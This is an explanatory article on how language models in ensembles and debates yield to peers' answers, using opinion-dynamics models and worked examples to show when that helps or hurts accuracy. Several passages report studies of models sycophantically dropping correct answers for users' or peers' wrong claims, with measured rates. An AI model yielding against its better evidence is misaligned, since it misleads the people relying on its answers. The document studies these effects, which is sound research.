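# Susceptibility to peer influence in language models and its effect on ensemble accuracy

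## The question and the concepts it uses

In the mathematical study of opinion change, susceptibility is the weight a group member gives to the others' answers when revising its own. Researchers now apply the idea to large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers increasingly ask several models the same question and let them read one another's answers before they give a final one.

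Suppose three models receive the same multiple-choice question. The first gets nine in ten questions of this kind right, and the other two about seven in ten. On this question, the first and second models pick B, which is correct, and the third picks C. A program then shows each model the other two answers, has all three answer again, and takes the most common answer. If no model changes its answer, B wins by two votes to one. If only the first model switches to C, C wins by two votes to one, and the group loses a question it had right before the models saw each other's answers. If the third model also switches, to B, the group still gets the question right.

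A model's peers are the models whose answers it sees. An ensemble is a set of models whose answers a program combines into a single answer. An exchange is any step in which the models see each other's answers or reasons and may revise their own. Researchers call an exchange a debate when it includes arguments and runs over several rounds.

Similar systems are already in use. Language Log's *LLM Council* describes a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that puts a question to several models, has them review and rank one another's answers, and has a "chairman" model write the final response. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a simpler system called Model Council, which runs a query on three models at the same time, according to CIOL. The committees in Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) come closest to the case above. Two or three models answer independently,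 then reply to one another's arguments, stating their current answer with each reply.

### Combining answers before and after an exchange

Ensembles usually combine multiple-choice answers by majority vote and numerical answers by averaging. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) mentions one system that votes on most tasks and averages when the task calls for a numerical score. The review also covers votes weighted by each model's stated confidence. In one comparison, weighted votes did slightly better than equal votes after the researchers calibrated the stated confidence, meaning they corrected it for how often the model is actually right.

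Both methods work on independent answers and on revised ones. Errors in independent answers partly cancel, but after the models exchange answers, one model's mistake can appear in three models' answers.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes voting and debate in one notation. Each of N models gives a first answer, and a voting function returns the most frequent one. In a debate, each model receives its neighbours' answers from the previous round and answers again, and the vote comes after round T. A plain vote is the case T = 0. In tests with five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks, most of the gain over a single copy came from having five answers to count. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% correct. Voting without any exchange gave 76.9%, while two to five rounds of debate in which all five copies read each other's answers gave between 70.5% and 73.8%. With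 Llama-3.1-8B, a single copy averaged 62.0%, voting gave 72.4%, and the same kind of debate gave between 67.6% and 69.3%.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theoretical results on whether interaction between models helps. Hu and colleagues prove that interaction beats a majority vote under certain conditions, while Choi and colleagues prove that debate does not change a model's expected belief in the right answer. The second result assumes that a model's belief equals the average belief of its neighbours. Five copies of one model come close to meeting this condition, but a group with one clearly better member does not, and in such a group it matters which models yield to which.

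### The DeGroot update

The standard model of yielding bears the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Every member of a group holds a number, and in each round every member replaces its number with a weighted average of all the numbers, its own included:

x(t+1) = Wx(t)

Here x(t) is the list of answers at round t, and W is a table whose entry wᵢⱼ is the weight that member i puts on member j. No weight is negative, and each row of W sums to one. For a single member i, the update is xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

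Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks*, call the diagonal entry wᵢᵢ a member's self-weight and 1 − wᵢᵢ its susceptibility. They also separate how much peers influence a member from which peers do. For example, a member's susceptibility is 0.6 whether it spreads that weight evenly over its peers or gives all of it to one.

One round with two models shows the arithmetic. Suppose the true value is 105. Model A, the more accurate one, first answers 100, and model B answers 140. A has a self-weight of 0.4 and B one of 0.9. After one round:

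- A answers 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 140 = 124
- B answers 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 140 = 136

A has closed 60% of the gap between the two answers, and B has closed 10%. When there is a single peer, a model's susceptibility is the fraction of the gap it closes. The table compares this result with no exchange and with the same two models after swapping their self-weights.

| | A's answer | B's answer | Average | Error of the average |
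|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 100 | 140 | 120 | 15 |
| One round, A easily moved (self-weights 0.4 and 0.9) | 124 | 136 | 130 | 25 |
| One round, B easily moved (self-weights 0.9 and 0.4) | 104 | 116 | 110 | 5 |

The three rows have the same first answers but different influence weights, meaning each first answer's share in the final average. In the second row, A's weight has dropped from a half to a quarter. More rounds would lower it further, until both models settled at about 134.

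### The pull of the first answer

In the DeGroot model a member has no memory of where it started. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added one. Parsegov, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2015), in *Novel Multidimensional Models of Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, give the update in a form that comes to this for one member:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0)

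In each round, member i's new answer is a weighted average of the DeGroot average, with weight λᵢ, and its own first answer, with weight 1 − λᵢ (the anchoring weight). If λᵢ = 1 for every member, the model reduces to the DeGroot model.

Self-weight and anchoring weight both look like stubbornness, but they behave differently. Go back to A and B with self-weights 0.4 and 0.9, and give A an anchoring weight of 0.25 and B none. After one round A answers 0.75 × 124 + 0.25 × 100 = 118, and B answers 136 as before. After three rounds they stand at about 122 and 133. If the rounds never stopped, both would end at 100, A's first answer, because A's anchor is the only thing in the system that stays put. B's high self-weight only slows it down. (Debates between language models usually run for a handful of rounds, so this limit is a fact about the mathematics more than a forecast.)

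Papers use "susceptibility" for both parameters, which can mislead anyone comparing their numbers. Tian, Wang and Bullo use it for 1 − wᵢᵢ. *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds* (Tian, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, uses it for the λᵢ of the Friedkin-Johnsen update. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls that same λᵢ the "anchoring weight", although it multiplies the group's average and a larger value means less anchoring. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by giving separate weights to a model's current answer, its neighbours' answers, its first answer, and a built-in leaning on the topic.

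The two meanings coincide only under what Parsegov and colleagues call the coupling condition, λᵢ = 1 − wᵢᵢ, where one number determines both kinds of stubbornness. They illustrate it with weights that researchers reconstructed from an experiment with four people. Three had self-weights between 0.215 and 0.286, and the fourth had a self-weight of 1 and ignored everyone else. Under this condition, A and B would never agree and would settle at about 119 and 140.

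For language models, the definitions can give substantially different values. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, had five copies of a model discuss a fictional person for 20 rounds and fitted the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen updates to the opinions. For Mistral Large, the DeGroot fit gives an average self-weight of 0.143, and so a susceptibility of 0.857. The Friedkin-Johnsen fit gives a λ of 0.979 and a self-weight of 0.272, which leaves a weight of roughly 0.71 for the peers' current answers. Someone could report 0.857, 0.979 or 0.71 as the susceptibility of Mistral Large. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, since the models could see their first answers only in the Friedkin-Johnsen runs.

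From here on, susceptibility means the total weight a model puts on its peers' answers when it revises, which in the DeGroot model is one minus the self-weight. Anchoring weight refers separately to the fixed pull towards the model's first answer. Self-weight and anchoring weight are indistinguishable in a single exchange, because the model's current answer is still its first answer.

### Conformity, sycophancy and good reasons to yield

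Conformity means giving up one's own answer for the answer that peers gave, and an experimenter can count how often it happens. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's classic 1951 experiment, participants went along with the group on about 32% of the trials in which it unanimously gave a wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts this idea to language models. The model must choose an answer after reading a prompt that lists seven earlier participants who all chose the same wrong letter.

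Conformity rates depend heavily on the questions asked. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) first let each model answer alone, then told it that several peers agreed on a different answer. On average across 23 models, a unanimous wrong group made a model drop its correct answer on 22.8% of broad multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of free-form factual questions. A conformity rate also leaves out the cases where peers correct a model's mistakes, so Hussain and Nielbo measure both resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps against wrong peers, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the peers are right.

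Sycophancy is agreement with a user's stated view against the model's own better answer. The review in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) shows that the literature has mostly treated sycophancy towards users and conformity towards peers separately. They may have a common root. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy is ordinary revision in which the model gives the user's claim more weight than the evidence for it deserves. When a user asserted an answer that conflicted with the model's own, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the same assertion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of these questions, the model's initial answer was wrong and the assertion was right, so Opus 5 also missed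 corrections by keeping its own answers. Users' false claims influenced the models almost as much when the models were told that only a private grader, and never the user, would see the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are simply seeking approval. The trustworthy sources were experts, textbooks and tool results. Another model's answer plausibly works in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

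A high weight on peers is appropriate when the peers are more accurate. Suppose two models make independent errors that average out to zero, and the first model's average squared error is three times the second's. The first model should then put three quarters of its weight on the second, a susceptibility of 0.75, which would be far too high for the second model. Shapira and colleagues add that one has to judge a revision by the support available at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. *BASIL* (2025) applies this principle by comparing a model's change of belief with the change that probability theory would prescribe. It counts a shift as sycophancy only if new information cannot account for it.

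Uncertainty is another legitimate reason for a model to change its answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times to see how much their answers varied, and then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7.0% of cases where all its sampled answers had agreed and in 77.2% of cases where they had not. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. Guo and colleagues call switching in the unanimous cases "pure sycophancy". That seems too strong, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time, and it then has good reason to consider another. The difference between the two groups of cases is still large for most of the models, which means that the weight a model gives to others' answers varies with how sure it is about the question.

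A model can express agreement with its peers without changing its answer. In Qian's committees, which discussed political and social questions without a correct answer, 70.7% to 96.3% of replies reported strong agreement when the instructions asked for a friendly tone, and 9.5% to 19.3% when they asked for a hostile one. Yet in over 90% of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first. Measuring susceptibility therefore requires tracking a model's answers, because the politeness of its replies is a poor guide to whether it was influenced.

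### Three questions

Whether susceptibility matters for ensembles comes down to three separate questions:

1. **Can anyone measure the weight?** The weights in W are not written down anywhere inside a language model. Researchers have to infer them from answers before and after an exchange, and the Mistral Large figures show how much the result can depend on the equation they fit.
2. **Is it a trait of the model?** If the weight changes with the topic, the number of peers or the model's certainty, then one number per model is of little use for predicting how that model will behave in a new group. The results of Guo and colleagues and of Hussain and Nielbo give some reason for doubt.
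3. **Does it cost accuracy when the accurate model has more of it?** For averages there is a theorem. Tian, Wang and Bullo prove that if each member receives an equal share of the attention that members pay to others, and the more accurate members are the more susceptible ones, the exchange makes the group's average worse. The proof assumes that the first answers are independent and free of systematic error. Models that learned from much the same text may well share their mistakes, so whether real ensembles lose accuracy in this way is something that only experiments can settle.

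## What an easily moved, accurate member does to an average

Whether an exchange helps or harms a group's average depends on the accuracy and influence weight of each member's first answer. A highly susceptible member's first answer contributes little to the result.

### From susceptibility to influence

Tian and colleagues divide each member's weights into two parts. Member i has a susceptibility sᵢ, and it spreads this over its peers in fixed proportions pᵢⱼ, which add up to one. So it puts a weight of 1 − sᵢ on its own answer and sᵢpᵢⱼ on the answer of member j. The DeGroot table of weights becomes

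W = I − S + SP

Here I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), S has the susceptibilities on its diagonal, and P holds the proportions.

Now let the rounds run until the members agree. Their final answer is a weighted sum of the first answers, with the influence weights vᵢ. The members would end in the same place if the count started one round later, so the same weights must give the same sum when they multiply the answers after round one. That can hold for every possible set of first answers only if

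vⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢwᵢⱼ

for every member j. Putting in the two kinds of weight and cancelling vⱼ on both sides leaves

vⱼsⱼ = Σᵢ vᵢsᵢpᵢⱼ

The left side is the influence that member j gives up in a round, and the right side is the influence that it gains from the others. Network researchers define a member's centrality cⱼ by an equation of the same shape, cⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢpᵢⱼ, which makes a member central when central members pay attention to it. The products vᵢsᵢ solve that equation too, so they are proportional to the centralities, and

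vᵢ ∝ cᵢ / sᵢ

If a member halves its susceptibility, its influence doubles relative to every other member. (The derivation needs every susceptibility to be above zero, at least one to be below one, and some chain of attention from each member to each other member.)

When there are only two models, each is the other's only peer, so their centralities are equal. Model A's influence weight is then B's susceptibility divided by the sum of both susceptibilities. In the earlier example, A first answered 100 and had a susceptibility of 0.6, while B first answered 140 and had a susceptibility of 0.1. A's influence weight is therefore 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and the two would settle at about 134.

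The formula fails when a member has an anchoring weight. In the earlier example, such a weight gave A all the influence, although A was the more susceptible of the two. Tian and colleagues' results about influence weights still apply, because they cover any process whose final answers are weighted averages of the initial answers.

### How much influence is best

Tian and colleagues assume that members' first answers are independent and that each member's errors average to zero. Under these assumptions, a member's error variance σᵢ² is its average squared error over many questions, so a higher σᵢ² means a less accurate member. The error variance of the final answer is Σᵢ vᵢ²σᵢ², where vᵢ is the weight of member i's first answer in the final answer.

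Suppose model A has an error variance of 1 and model B has one of 2. Their plain average has an error variance of (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75, which is better than either model alone. If they first exchange answers until they agree, the outcome depends on their susceptibilities:

| Susceptibility of A | Susceptibility of B | A's influence weight | Error variance of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as B's | Same as A's | 0.50 | 0.75 |
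| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

When A, the accurate model, is three times as susceptible as B, the pair does worse than A alone. When A is half as susceptible as B, the pair reaches the lowest error variance that any weighting can give. In the last row, A barely moves toward B's answer and B nearly copies A's, but the result is still worse than the plain average because B's independent information has almost disappeared.

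One expression covers all four rows. Let d be the amount by which A's influence weight exceeds one half. The error variance is

0.75 − d + 3d²

If A loses influence, d is negative and both terms add to the error. If A gains influence, the first term reduces the error and the second increases it. The error is lowest at d = 1/6 and returns to 0.75 at d = 1/3. So the exchange helps when B is between one and five times as susceptible as A. It helps most when B is twice as susceptible, which matches the ratio of the error variances.

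In the long run, only the ratio of the two models' susceptibilities matters. Susceptibilities of 0.06 and 0.02 lead to the same final answer as 0.6 and 0.2, and two highly susceptible models don't make the average less accurate if they are equally susceptible. Whether high susceptibility in the accurate model is a problem therefore depends on the other model's susceptibility.

For groups of any size, Tian and colleagues prove the following:

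- The exchange gives the best possible average exactly when influence is proportional to 1/σᵢ². The error variance is then 1 divided by the sum of all the 1/σᵢ².
- It improves the average if influence rises with accuracy, as long as no member's influence exceeds a less accurate member's by more than the ratio of their error variances. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. For A and B it guarantees a gain up to a ratio of two to one, while the real limit is five to one.
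- It makes the average worse whenever influence runs in the opposite order to accuracy.

Giving the less accurate members even slightly more influence always hurts, while giving the more accurate members more influence can go too far. Tian and colleagues give the condition under which it cannot. When the members are ranked by accuracy, the best member alone, the plain average of the best two, and so on up to all but the last must each be more accurate than the plain average of the whole group. Any weights that give more accurate members more influence will then help. With two models, this requires B's error variance to be more than three times A's. Three models with variances of 1, 4 and 9 also meet the condition. With variances of 1, 2 and 16, the exchange helps even if the second-best member has the most influence, the best member the next most and the third the least, since most of the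 gain comes from reducing the third member's influence.

If all members have the same error variance, equal weights are already the best, so no exchange of this kind can improve the average. Five copies of one model answering the same questions have the same error variance, so they can gain from an exchange only through something the averaging model leaves out, such as an argument that exposes a mistake.

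### Uneven attention and short exchanges

The results above concern influence, which depends on susceptibility alone only when all members receive equal attention. Tian and colleagues call this a democratic network. All members then have equal centrality, and member i's influence is proportional to 1/sᵢ. A debate is democratic if every model reads every other model's answer and weights its peers equally. In such a network, the exchange is optimal if and only if each member's susceptibility is proportional to its error variance.

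In a star network, models B and C read only A's answer, while A reads both of theirs. If A splits its attention evenly, its centrality is one half, and the other two have a quarter each. If A has a susceptibility of 0.6 and the others 0.3, all three end up with an influence weight of one third, so the exchange doesn't change the average. If all three read one another instead, A's weight falls to one fifth. An accurate model can thus be twice as susceptible as its peers without making the average worse, provided that they give it enough attention. An inaccurate model at the centre would keep its influence in the same way, which is less desirable.

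Language models rarely exchange answers until they agree, so the results after one or two rounds matter at least as much. After a single round, A's influence weight in the pair's average is

(1 − A's susceptibility + B's susceptibility) / 2

and what counts is the difference between the susceptibilities, rather than their ratio. With 0.6 and 0.2, the error variance after one round is already 1.07, most of the way from 0.75 to 1.19. After two rounds it is 1.16. With 0.06 and 0.02 it reaches only 0.77 after one round, although the two pairs would finish in the same place. For a short debate one therefore needs the actual levels of susceptibility. A ranking of the models by susceptibility gives the direction of the effect in a democratic network, but says little about its size.

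The economists Golub and Jackson (2010) studied a related question for very large groups in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*. They also assume independent errors that average out to zero, and they prove that a growing group's opinions all converge on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero. This is a much weaker requirement than beating the plain average. Take a large democratic group, half of it like A with susceptibility 0.6 and half like B with 0.2. At any size, its error variance after the exchange is 58% higher than that of the plain average, but both variances shrink to zero as the group grows, so the group is wise in Golub and Jackson's sense. An ensemble of three to five models never gets near that limit, since at least one member always has a fifth of the influence or more. For fixed groups, Golub and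 Jackson cite an earlier result by DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel that the consensus uses the members' information optimally only under a "knife-edge" condition on the weights. Exact proportionality to 1/σᵢ² is such a condition. Small ensembles will almost always miss it, so the size and direction of the miss are what matter.

### When the member improves and the average gets worse

So far the more susceptible model looks like the one at fault. But A can be behaving sensibly and still damage the group.

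Suppose A revises once, with a susceptibility of 1/3, while B keeps its answer. A's new answer is two thirds its own and one third B's, so its error variance falls from 1 to 4/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 2 = 0.67, the lowest A could get. The average of the two final answers gives A's first answer a weight of one third and B's a weight of two thirds, so its error variance is 1/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 2 = 1.0. The revision therefore lowers A's error variance by a third but raises that of the group average by a third, from the 0.75 of the plain average of the first answers.

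The loss occurs because A revises and B does not, so the average counts B's answer twice, once directly and once through A. Using A's revised answer alone avoids the loss and gives an error variance of 0.67. Alternatively, B could revise too. Its best susceptibility is 2/3, and if both models revise by the amount that is best for them, they agree after one round on an answer with the same error variance. In this pair, the susceptibility that is best for each model also produces the best average.

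Under these assumptions, A benefits from B's answer at any susceptibility below 2/3. This follows from a condition in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024), which shows that even an expert gains from giving some weight to a less accurate group. But if B doesn't move, the average gets worse as A's susceptibility increases. For any susceptibility between 0 and 2/3, a test that scores A before and after the exchange would then report a success, even though a test that scores the average would report a failure.

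Pilgrim and Becker express the general relation in one line:

change in average individual error = change in the error of the group's average + change in the variance of the answers

All errors here are squared. The relation holds for any set of numbers, however they were produced. When members become more similar, the last term is negative, so the average individual error always falls more, or rises less, than the error of the group's average. For example, with susceptibilities of 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B, the average individual error falls from 1.5 to 1.19 in the long run, while the error of their average rises from 0.75 to 1.19. The error of A, the more accurate model, also rises because A moves too far, but B's error falls by more than A's rises.

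They checked the relation in 2,236 trials from six published experiments, with one group answering one question in each trial. Answers became more similar in 90% of the trials, and in those trials the individuals did better than the group average, as a mathematical identity guarantees. The informative result is that in groups whose members all had the same number of neighbours and saw one another's numerical answers, people who revised were more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average got worse. The same was true in free discussion. In groups with one highly connected member, individuals did not reliably improve when the average got worse.

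The most accurate quarter of people, judged by their answers to other questions, were also more likely to improve than not. Pilgrim and Becker add that quartiles are too coarse to identify real experts. In one of their six data sets, accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on the next, so some people in the top quarter may have been lucky.

### Experiments with people

The idea that accurate people yield less to others is older than the theorem. Tian and colleagues trace it to the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the mid-20th century to collect expert forecasts. Participants revise their estimates over several rounds after controlled feedback on the others' estimates. In the early experiments, those who kept their estimates ("holdouts") were more accurate than those who changed them ("swingers").

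*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports the most direct test. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of people in a crowd wearing hats. More accurate answers earned more money. The researchers ran 13 trials, each with two networks of 40 people. In the decentralised network, each person saw the average answer of four neighbours. In the centralised network, one randomly chosen person saw the average answer of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. Everyone answered once alone and then revised twice. The remaining 320 people, in eight control groups, revised twice without seeing anyone else's answers.

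In the decentralised networks, the group average's error fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, with decreases in 12 of the 13 groups. In the control groups it fell from 0.69 to 0.68, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Individual error in the decentralised networks fell by more, from 0.99 to 0.76, as Pilgrim and Becker's relation requires when answers converge.

If everyone had been equally susceptible, the average should not have moved. Becker and colleagues therefore looked at who had revised. People with larger errors made larger revisions, but possibly only because they had started further from their neighbours. Holding that distance constant, the researchers found a correlation of 0.25 between error and size of revision. They call this correlation the revision coefficient, and they also calculated it for each group on each question. Becker's dissertation, *The Network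 Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), which includes this experiment, reports a correlation of −0.71 between the coefficient and the change in the average's error over 59 estimates by decentralised groups, meaning that the average tended to improve more when accurate people revised less.

Becker and colleagues also estimated self-weights directly. In the first revision, 83.5% of answers landed between the person's own first answer and the neighbours' average, with a mean self-weight of 0.63. In the second revision the figures were 80.8% and 0.74. The remaining answers either moved away from the neighbours' average or went past it. Among the answers that fitted, the self-weight was roughly

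0.74 − 0.05 × error

with error in standardised units. This is a weak link. Someone with no error has a susceptibility of 0.26, and someone with an error of two units has 0.36. By the long-run formula, the first person has about 1.4 times the influence of the second. On counting questions, the link between error and self-weight was significant only after the researchers took logarithms of the estimates.

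The theorem needs the averaging model, which the experiment by Becker and colleagues supports fairly well. The support for the role of susceptibility is weaker, because they randomised who saw whom but did not manipulate how susceptible people were. They also did not see the harmful case as a regular pattern. The average revision coefficient was positive in all 13 decentralised groups, between 0.06 and 0.47. Their finding that an average gets worse when accurate members yield more comes from simulations that reverse the link between error and self-weight.

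The theorem and the experiment also differ in a way that matters for language models. In the theorem, accuracy is a lasting property of a member, but in the experiment a person's error on one question barely predicted their error on another. The correlation averaged 0.04 for counts and 0.03 for percentages. So the people who moved less on a question were those who happened to be close on it and perhaps had some sense that they were. In an ensemble with one clearly stronger model, by contrast, that model could be the less susceptible one overall and still yield too easily on the questions where it is right.

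The centralised networks show the effect of centrality, the other half of the formula. The error of the average fell from 0.56 to 0.32 when the central person's first answer pulled the average towards the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it pulled the average away. Across all questions, the error did not change reliably, as expected with a randomly chosen centre. According to Becker, the change in the average correlated at 0.92 with the gap between the central person's answer and the group's first average. The revision coefficient no longer correlated significantly with improvement, so in a strongly centralised group, one member's position can matter more than everyone's susceptibility.

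Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, used the link between accuracy and stubbornness to develop a method for combining estimates. They reanalysed an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which 144 people, in groups of 12, answered six questions about Switzerland and revised their answers after seeing others'. For each person and question, they calculated how much weight the person gave to the others' answers. The average weight was 0.53, with one cluster of people near 0 and another near 1. They then discarded the revised answers and combined only the first answers of the people who had barely moved, using the exchange only to test who was sure of something.

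The whole crowd estimated the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy at 302 km, and the people who resisted influence estimated it at 714 km. The true length is 734 km. For the number of assaults registered in 2006 (9,272), the crowd gave 3,685, and most versions of the method gave between about 6,000 and 7,700. The method improved on the crowd's estimate for four of the six questions and found no distinct group of resisters for the other two. Selecting people by their stated confidence instead brought no significant change, and confidence had almost no relation to resistance (R² = 0.03).

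These gains are large, but they come from six questions put to the same 144 people, and the researchers developed seven variants of the method on the same data they report. The resisters also differed from question to question, and only one pair of questions shared significantly more resisters than expected by chance. Like the near-zero correlations in Becker and colleagues' data, this suggests that people's resistance depends more on what they know about a particular question than on a fixed disposition.

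Evidence also suggests that susceptibility is partly a disposition. Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, asked people 29 questions about very large quantities. They grouped participants by how far they moved on the first 24 questions, and the groups still differed clearly on the last five. The "confident" quarter kept their own answer about seven times as often as they adopted the others', while the ratio for "followers" was below two. The median susceptibility was 0.34. People seem to have a general level of susceptibility, with large swings around it.

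### When errors are not independent

Since language models may share their mistakes, it is worth redoing the example with correlated errors. If the errors have covariance k, the pair's error variance gains an extra term, 2 × A's weight × B's weight × k. The table gives the long-run results for the same susceptibilities as before, with A's first:

| Correlation of errors | Plain average | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
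|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.19 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.45 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.61 | 1.17 | 1.01 |

A alone has an error variance of 1 in every row. With independent errors, averaging A with B was clearly better than using A alone. At a correlation of 0.5 it is worse, because B's answer now adds less new information but just as much error. A's best influence weight rises from 0.67 to 0.82, and above a correlation of about 0.71 it would be best to ignore B. The near-copying in the last column, which was harmful with independent errors, becomes the best of these options.

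An easily moved accurate model still makes the average less accurate when the models' errors are correlated, but by somewhat less. Compared with the plain average, susceptibilities of 0.6 for the more accurate model and 0.2 for the other add 0.44 to the error variance when errors are independent, 0.35 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.30 at 0.8. With two models, reducing the influence of the more accurate one increases the error variance at any correlation below one.

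With three models, the average can improve even when the least accurate model has the most influence. Suppose two of the models are copies that always make the same error, with variance 1, and the third is slightly less accurate, with an independent error of variance 1.2. The plain average has an error variance of 0.58. If the third model is less susceptible than the copies and ends up with 45% of the influence, the error variance falls to 0.55. The average improves because the plain average gives the copies' shared error two-thirds of the weight. Deciding which models should be more susceptible therefore requires knowing which ones make the same mistakes, as well as how accurate each one is.

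If all members have the same systematic error, every weighted average of their answers has it too, and no pattern of susceptibility can correct it. If they have different biases, the direction of a member's error can matter more than its size. Three models that are off by −4, −4 and +6 have an average error of about −0.67. The third model is the least accurate, yet raising its influence weight from one third to 0.4 removes the error from the average. For this reason, Becker and colleagues sorted their central participants by the direction in which they pulled the average rather than by accuracy.

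Human estimates do not fit the theorem's assumption well. Jayles and colleagues found that people generally underestimate large quantities. Madirolas and de Polavieja tried a model much like the theorem's, in which everyone aims at the truth with a different amount of noise, and it predicted their data very poorly. A model with differently biased groups fitted better. They suggest that on the border question, some people may have estimated the straight-line distance between the border's two ends (about 288 km) and others the length of its actual, winding shape. Someone who pictured the shape would have had little reason to move toward the much lower estimates.

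Pilgrim and Becker's second result helps to show what a bias does. Write eᵢ for member i's error, ē for the error of the plain average, and dᵢ for the member's distance from that average. Since eᵢ = dᵢ + ē, squaring and rearranging gives

dᵢ = (eᵢ² − dᵢ² − ē²) / 2ē

The average moves towards the members with more influence, so its movement depends on how influence varies with dᵢ. By this equation, the dependence splits into a part for squared error and a part for squared distance from the average. Pilgrim and Becker call the correlation of influence with accuracy *calibration* and the correlation of influence with closeness to the average *herding*. The final error of the average, as a multiple of its first error, is

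1 + (u / 2ē²) × (D × herding − E × calibration)

where u measures how unequal the influence weights are (their standard deviation divided by their mean), and D and E are the standard deviations of the squared distances and squared errors. The average gets worse whenever the herding term is larger than the calibration term. It can also get worse when calibration is so strong that the average goes far past the truth.

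Suppose three models answer 60, 70 and 95 when the truth is 100. Their average is 75. If half of the influence goes to the model nearest the average, which answered 70, and a quarter goes to each of the others, the group ends at 73.75. If half goes instead to the model that answered 95, the group ends at 80. When a group shares a bias, its most accurate member tends to be an outlier, so anything that favours typical answers reduces that member's influence. With two models the herding term vanishes, because both are equally far from their average. Examples with pairs, including A and B, therefore don't show this problem.

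Pilgrim and Becker did not measure calibration or herding in their 2,236 trials. They say the data do not allow it, because in most of the groups the only source of unequal influence was stubbornness, which they could not estimate. Becker and colleagues had estimated self-weights in one of the six data sets, so measurement may be possible in some cases. So far, though, the split between calibration and herding is theoretical, with little direct evidence about how large each part is.

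Jayles and colleagues report that people gave others' answer more weight the further it was from their own, up to a gap of about two and a half orders of magnitude. This habit helps when errors are independent and unbiased, because a person whose answer is far from the others' usually has a large error. When the group shares a bias, the habit can reduce accuracy. In the group that answered 60, 70 and 95, the model that answered 95 is the most accurate but also the furthest from its peers, so the habit would make it the most susceptible of the three. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reached a compatible conclusion in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that whether influence helped depended on the distribution of the first answers as well as the structure of the network.

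People partly avoid the problem because they give more weight to answers higher than their own than to lower ones, according to *Crowd control*, an analysis of estimates of large quantities. Those who guessed low then move up more than those who guessed high move down, which offsets some of the shared underestimation. In such a group, a member's susceptibility depends on whether their answer is above or below the others, so a single number per member would miss the difference that helps the average.

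## When yielding changes a vote

The results for averages concern numbers, which can move part of the way towards one another. Most tests of language models instead have answers that are either right or wrong. Five of the seven benchmarks that Choi and colleagues used have a fixed set of options. The other two consist of arithmetic problems, where a close answer is still wrong.

On a yes-or-no question, a model either keeps its answer or switches, so a susceptibility of 0.4 can only mean a 40% chance of adopting the peer's answer. Averaging lets an accurate model gain from a less accurate one because their errors partly cancel, but random switching doesn't cancel errors. If a model is right 80% of the time, its peer is right 60% of the time, and the model adopts the peer's answer with probability q, its accuracy becomes 0.8 − 0.2q, so any switching makes it worse. *Online Mixture of Experts*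 (2025) gives the general rule that, when two independent members are both better than chance on a two-option question, no method that uses only their answers beats following the more accurate member.

A stronger model can gain from a weaker peer's answer only if it yields more readily when it is wrong than when it is right, a difference that a single susceptibility score per model can't capture.

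### One model and one peer

Measuring a model's susceptibility to peers requires both its resistance (the share of right answers it keeps when peers are wrong) and its receptivity (the share of wrong answers it corrects when peers are right). Hussain and Nielbo found that resistance and conformity (the share of right answers it gives up for the peers' wrong one) add up to slightly less than one, because in 2–9% of the cases with wrong peers the model moved to a third answer or gave none.

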